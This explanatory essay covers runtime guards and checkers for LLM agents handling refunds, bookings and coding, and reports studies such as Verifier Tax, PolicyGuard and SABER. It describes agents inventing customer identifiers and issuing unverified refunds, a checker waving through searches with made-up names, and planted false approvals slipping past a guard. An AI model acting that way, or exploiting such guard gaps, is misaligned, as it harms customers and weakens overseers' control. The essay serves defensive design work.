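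Most of these fields should be easy to add, because the scaffolding has the information when it calls a tool. But a field for approvals stays empty unless the agent stops to ask for them, so better records may also require the agent to work differently with the user. Each entry also has to come from something more reliable than the model, which rules out trust labels the model chose and approvals it reported.

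Aircraft engineers have an advantage here, because they can design the sensors and the requirements together. To let software block reverse thrust in flight, for example, they fit switches that detect weight on the wheels. This is only a substitute for detecting whether the plane is on the ground, since on a flooded runway a plane can skim across the water with too little weight on its wheels to operate the switches. But engineers can study how the switches fail, add a second signal such as wheel speed, and test the combination on a wet runway.

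An agent's developers work mostly with inboxes, calendars and bank systems that other people built for other purposes. They can add an approval button and record when the user presses it, so a rule about approvals can refer to that record. They have no comparable way to detect whether an invoice is honest or whether advice will harm the person who receives it.

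## What happens to the task after an action is blocked

A guard with good rules and good records can block an unapproved payment to an electrician. But the user still wants the electrician paid, and that will happen only if the agent then finds a permitted way to do it.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates three rates. The *success rate* is the share of tasks that end in the right state, such as a refund of the right amount on the right card. The *safe success rate* counts only successes in which the agent broke no rule. The *unsafe success rate* counts the other successes, such as a correct refund that the agent issued without checking who was asking. Unsafe successes matter because an agent that skips this check would also refund an impostor.

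Suppose 100 customers ask a shop's agent for refunds, and in 80 of the conversations the agent tries one forbidden action. A guard blocks 75 of the 80, or 94%. After a block, the agent finds a permitted route to the refund in 6 cases and gets nowhere in the other 69. Here are made-up results for the same tasks with and without the guard:

| Outcome | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
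| Safe success | 10 | 16 |
| Unsafe success | 50 | 4 |
| Failure with no rule broken | 10 | 79 |
| Failure with a rule broken | 30 | 1 |

The guard prevents nearly all the violations, but the number of customers who get their refund properly rises only from 10 to 16. Total success falls from 60 to 20 because most of the unsafe successes become failures. A guard that blocks only forbidden actions never interferes with a run that would have been safe, so it can't lower the safe success rate except by chance. If safe success falls too, the most likely cause is that the guard also blocks actions the rules allow.

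### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues compared three designs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, using two open models, GPT-OSS-20B (20 billion parameters) and GLM-4-9B (9 billion). In the simplest design, the model's actions take effect immediately. In Triad, the same model plans each step, writes the action, and then checks it under a separate prompt. Triad-Safety also includes the airline's or shop's rules in the checking prompt.

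If the checker rejects an action, the model gets the reason and tries again. After three rejections in a turn, the last attempt goes through anyway. Unlike the deterministic guards described earlier, this checker is a fallible language model. Each model attempted 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times under each design, for a total of 2,970 runs.

| Tasks | Model | Success, no checker | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, no checker | Safe success, Triad | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
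|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Airline | GLM-4-9B | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Retail | GPT-OSS-20B | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Retail | GLM-4-9B | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The checker caught up to 94.1% of forbidden actions by Dantas and colleagues' count, but the safe success rate (SSR) stayed below 5% in all but one setting. SSR was close to zero without a checker and was never lower with Triad-Safety, so the table doesn't support their listed finding that "Enforcement reduces SSR". The designs with a checker clearly used more computation, with 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

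In most violations, the agent made up identifying details instead of getting them from the customer. An audit found violations of this kind in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, which is hard to reconcile with a checker that catches 94% of forbidden actions. At least 620 of the runs with these violations had a checker. If their violations were the 6% that got through, the checker must have rejected nearly 10,000 others, but the whole study recorded fewer than 3,000 rejections. The 94% figure therefore probably leaves out many of the invented identifiers. Under its published prompt, the checker must approve every search for a customer's record, so a search with a made-up name would pass.

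Under Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B completed 20.9% of the airline tasks in which at least one action was blocked, only slightly below its 23.3% rate for all airline tasks. Across both models, runs with a rejection and no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither and 7.7% for runs with both. The paper's near-zero recovery figure for retail comes from a narrower count of safety rejections, in which GPT-OSS-20B recovered in none of three cases. The paper's broader measure gives 6% to 17%.

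Agents invented identifiers even when no checker was present, and over 95% of rejections were not followed by another in the same turn. Both findings count against the suggestion by Dantas and colleagues that blocked agents look for another unsafe route. In the 28 runs where an agent failed three times in a row, the reason for rejection was the same each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped. In a separate retail test, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased success only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further improvement.

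In the experiment, these two small models rarely completed τ-bench tasks within the rules, with or without a checker. The experiment provides little evidence about stronger models or better guards. Nobody has replicated the figures, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence Very Low.

### Results with stronger models

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports much better results on τ²-bench with a deterministic guard and three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the guard raised success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The improvement was largest in the 33 combinations of model and airline task in which the guard blocked something, where success was 31.1 percentage points higher than without it. Gemini's airline success, however, fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Agent-C, described earlier, also achieved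 full compliance with slightly higher utility on τ-bench.

Stronger models can't be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues put their guard around a model with 26 billion parameters, not much larger than GPT-OSS-20B. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent completed tasks more consistently over repeated attempts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that deterministic checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, from 29.6% to 42.0% on airline tasks. With the larger model Qwen3-235B, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found that success rose by 15 percentage points and the share of runs with a wrongful change fell by 19 points.

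Blocking helps so much on these tasks partly because the right answer is often to refuse. If a customer demands a cancellation that the policy forbids, a guard that blocks it leaves the database exactly as it should be. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, count 24 tasks of this kind among the 50 airline tasks and report them separately. They compared a guard written in ordinary code, which sees the proposed call but not the conversation, with a second language model that reads the whole conversation and tells the agent which step is missing. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts:

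| Agent | Guard | Requests to refuse | Requests to carry out | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 75.0% | 19.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | Code | 87.5% | 19.2% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | Second model | 100% | 19.2% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 95.8% | 50.0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Code | 100% | 19.2% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Second model | 100% | 57.7% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 75.0% | 23.1% | 48% |
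| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Code | 79.2% | 11.5% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Second model | 100% | 23.1% | 60% |

Most of the improvement was in refusals. Neither guard helped much with requests that the agent had to carry out, and the code guard made Claude much worse at them. That guard couldn't distinguish a booking the customer had confirmed from an identical one the customer hadn't, and its fixed error messages led agents to retry blindly. The second model had the same weakness when Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from it, and it approved no changes in 104 runs of tasks that required one.

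This is a good argument for giving guards more information, but the guard doesn't have to be a language model, since a temporal rule could use the same confirmation if the scaffolding recorded it as an event. The second model's judgement also comes with no guarantee. In a test with false approvals planted in the agent's data, 2 changes got through in 96 runs with the guard, compared with 11 without it.

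Badly written rules can make a task impossible. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules. It turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication succeeded, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never start. Their compiler checks for such faults before the guard runs, and it repaired or rejected 36.7% of the proposed airline rules.

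Protecting against attackers can also reduce task completion much more than enforcing a shop's refund policy does. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that a policy based on where data came from cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which forbids important actions once the agent has read untrusted text, reduced completion to 33.2%. CaMeL's policy checks had a similar effect in the banking test described earlier.

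### The few steps that decide the outcome

A designer who wants to limit these costs can concentrate the checks on the actions that matter most. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, looked for them by comparing agents' τ-bench runs with successful reference runs. They counted how many *mutating* actions, which change something outside the agent, each run had above or below the reference number. They did the same for actions that only look something up, and estimated how each difference affected the odds of success:

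| Model | Tasks | Odds multiplied by, per mutating action | Odds multiplied by, per lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Suppose Claude has a 75% chance of completing an airline task, which means odds of 3 to 1. One extra or missing mutating action multiplies those odds by 0.04, to 0.12 to 1, which is a chance of about 11%. One extra or missing lookup lowers the chance from 75% to about 71%.

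Part of this difference comes from τ-bench's scoring, since an extra cancellation changes the final database while an extra search doesn't. The result is still useful to designers, because mutating actions made up only 14% to 18% of the steps. SABER asks the user to confirm each of them, which interrupts about one turn in six. It also reminds the model of the relevant rules just before it acts and removes stale text from the conversation. Together, these measures raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on airline tasks by a relative 28%. The confirmations came from a simulated user, though, and a real one might approve requests without reading them.

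Cuadron and colleagues also found that some of τ-bench's reference solutions break the benchmark's own policies. In one, the agent exchanges an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. No run can be both successful and safe on such a task, so these errors limit the safe success rates that Sah and colleagues could have found.

### Commands known to be safe

Machines often have a better response to a dangerous command than refusing it. If the pilot of an Airbus in normal flight pulls the stick all the way back, the plane's computers raise the nose but keep the wing just short of a stall.

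In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a general form of this idea called the *Simplex architecture*. The machine is normally run by an advanced controller that is too complicated to verify, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A small decision program switches control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which it couldn't recover. The proof of safety covers the simple controller, the decision program and a model of the machine. It requires no assumptions about the advanced controller, much as the payment guard's proof requires none about the language model.

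Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs this distance to stop:

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

If the decision program checks every tenth of a second, it has to take over when a check finds the obstacle less than about 44 metres away, rather than 40, because the advanced controller might accelerate before the next check. At 4 metres per second squared, the car would cover another 2 metres in that time and reach 20.4 metres per second, from which it needs 41.6 metres to stop.

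*Shields* apply similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, where a system would otherwise have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described the method in 2017. Software starts with all the states that satisfy a safety rule, then removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until no such states remain. For example, a nearly full water tank may satisfy the rule "never overflow", but if its pump is running and takes one time step to stop, the tank will overflow whatever the controller does, so the software removes that state. The shield then offers the learner only actions that keep the system inside the remaining set, or replaces an action that would take it outside.

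Both methods need a model of how the environment responds and a safe action available in every state the system is allowed to enter. A car can usually brake, but an agent that handles refunds may have no comparable safe action.

### Halfway through a refund

Suppose a shop's agent has cancelled a customer's order for shoes and now tries to send the refund to the wrong card. The guard refuses. Stopping at this point leaves the customer with neither the shoes nor the money, and each alternative has problems of its own:

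| Fallback | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Restore the order | Someone else may have bought the last pair |
| Refund the original card | The customer may have closed the account |
| Ask the customer | The customer may have left the conversation |
| Pass the case to an employee | The customer waits, and the employee may not know which steps the agent has taken |

A designer can avoid much of this by changing the order of the steps. If the agent checks the card and gets the customer's agreement before it cancels anything, a refusal leaves the order as it was. Working backwards, as a shield does, would also produce the rule that the agent may not cancel an order until a permitted refund is available. The shop could also provide one tool that cancels and refunds together, and does neither if either step fails.

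An agent can also check that an action can be undone before taking it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) tests this precaution with GuardedAct, an agent that repairs failing computer services. GuardedAct first tries each repair in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and checks that it can reverse the change. When a repair didn't work, GuardedAct undid it 90% of the time, compared with 55% for a language model acting directly. Over 500 trials, it also restored more services (87.4% against 64.0%) and damaged healthy ones less often (5.2% against 25.6%). This approach suits changes to software settings much better than emails or bank transfers, which the agent may be unable to take back.

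### Finding another way

Sometimes the guard can find a permitted alternative itself. Sankar and colleagues built a search that makes small changes to a refused call, within limits meant to preserve the user's intent, and returns a new call only with a proof that the policy allows it. If an agent with 40 units left in its budget tries to spend 70, the search can return a call that spends 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

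The researchers ran this search on 1,613 refusals recorded on τ²-bench. Only 252 were of a kind that different arguments could fix, and the search repaired 88 of them, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of those 88 cases, the repair was to send a refund to the original payment method. The other 1,361 refusals called for a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval, or no action at all. The agents never received the repairs, so the test didn't measure how many more tasks they would have completed with them.

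More often, the agent has to make a new plan. When LeanGuard returned only a notice that it had not carried out a call, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the refused actions. This rose to 9.1% when the notice included the broken rule and a hint. These rates are low partly because many of the refused actions should never happen. Overall task success was 70.9% with the hints and 72.7% without any guard, a difference that could be due to chance.

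Recovery can be much more common when an agent only has to revise an offer. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tested agents that negotiate sales. In 42 of 50 negotiations, an agent recovered from a rejected proposal and the negotiation ended in a valid agreement. Warning an agent before it reaches a forbidden step can also give it more room to replan. At the same safety threshold, the household agent described earlier completed far more tasks when ProbGuard warned it than when ProbGuard stopped it.

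If the agent can't find another way, a person can take over. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that blocks a coding agent's actions if they are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent can then try something safer or ask for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Cursor, whose coding tool has a similar classifier, reports that the tool interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats and that most blocked agents continue in a safer way. Neither company reports how often agents complete these tasks safely.

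Handing a blocked task to a person works best when that person has enough time and information to finish it. A refund can usually wait until the next morning, but the employee who takes it over needs a record of what the agent has already done. Without one, the employee might leave the customer unpaid or send the money twice.
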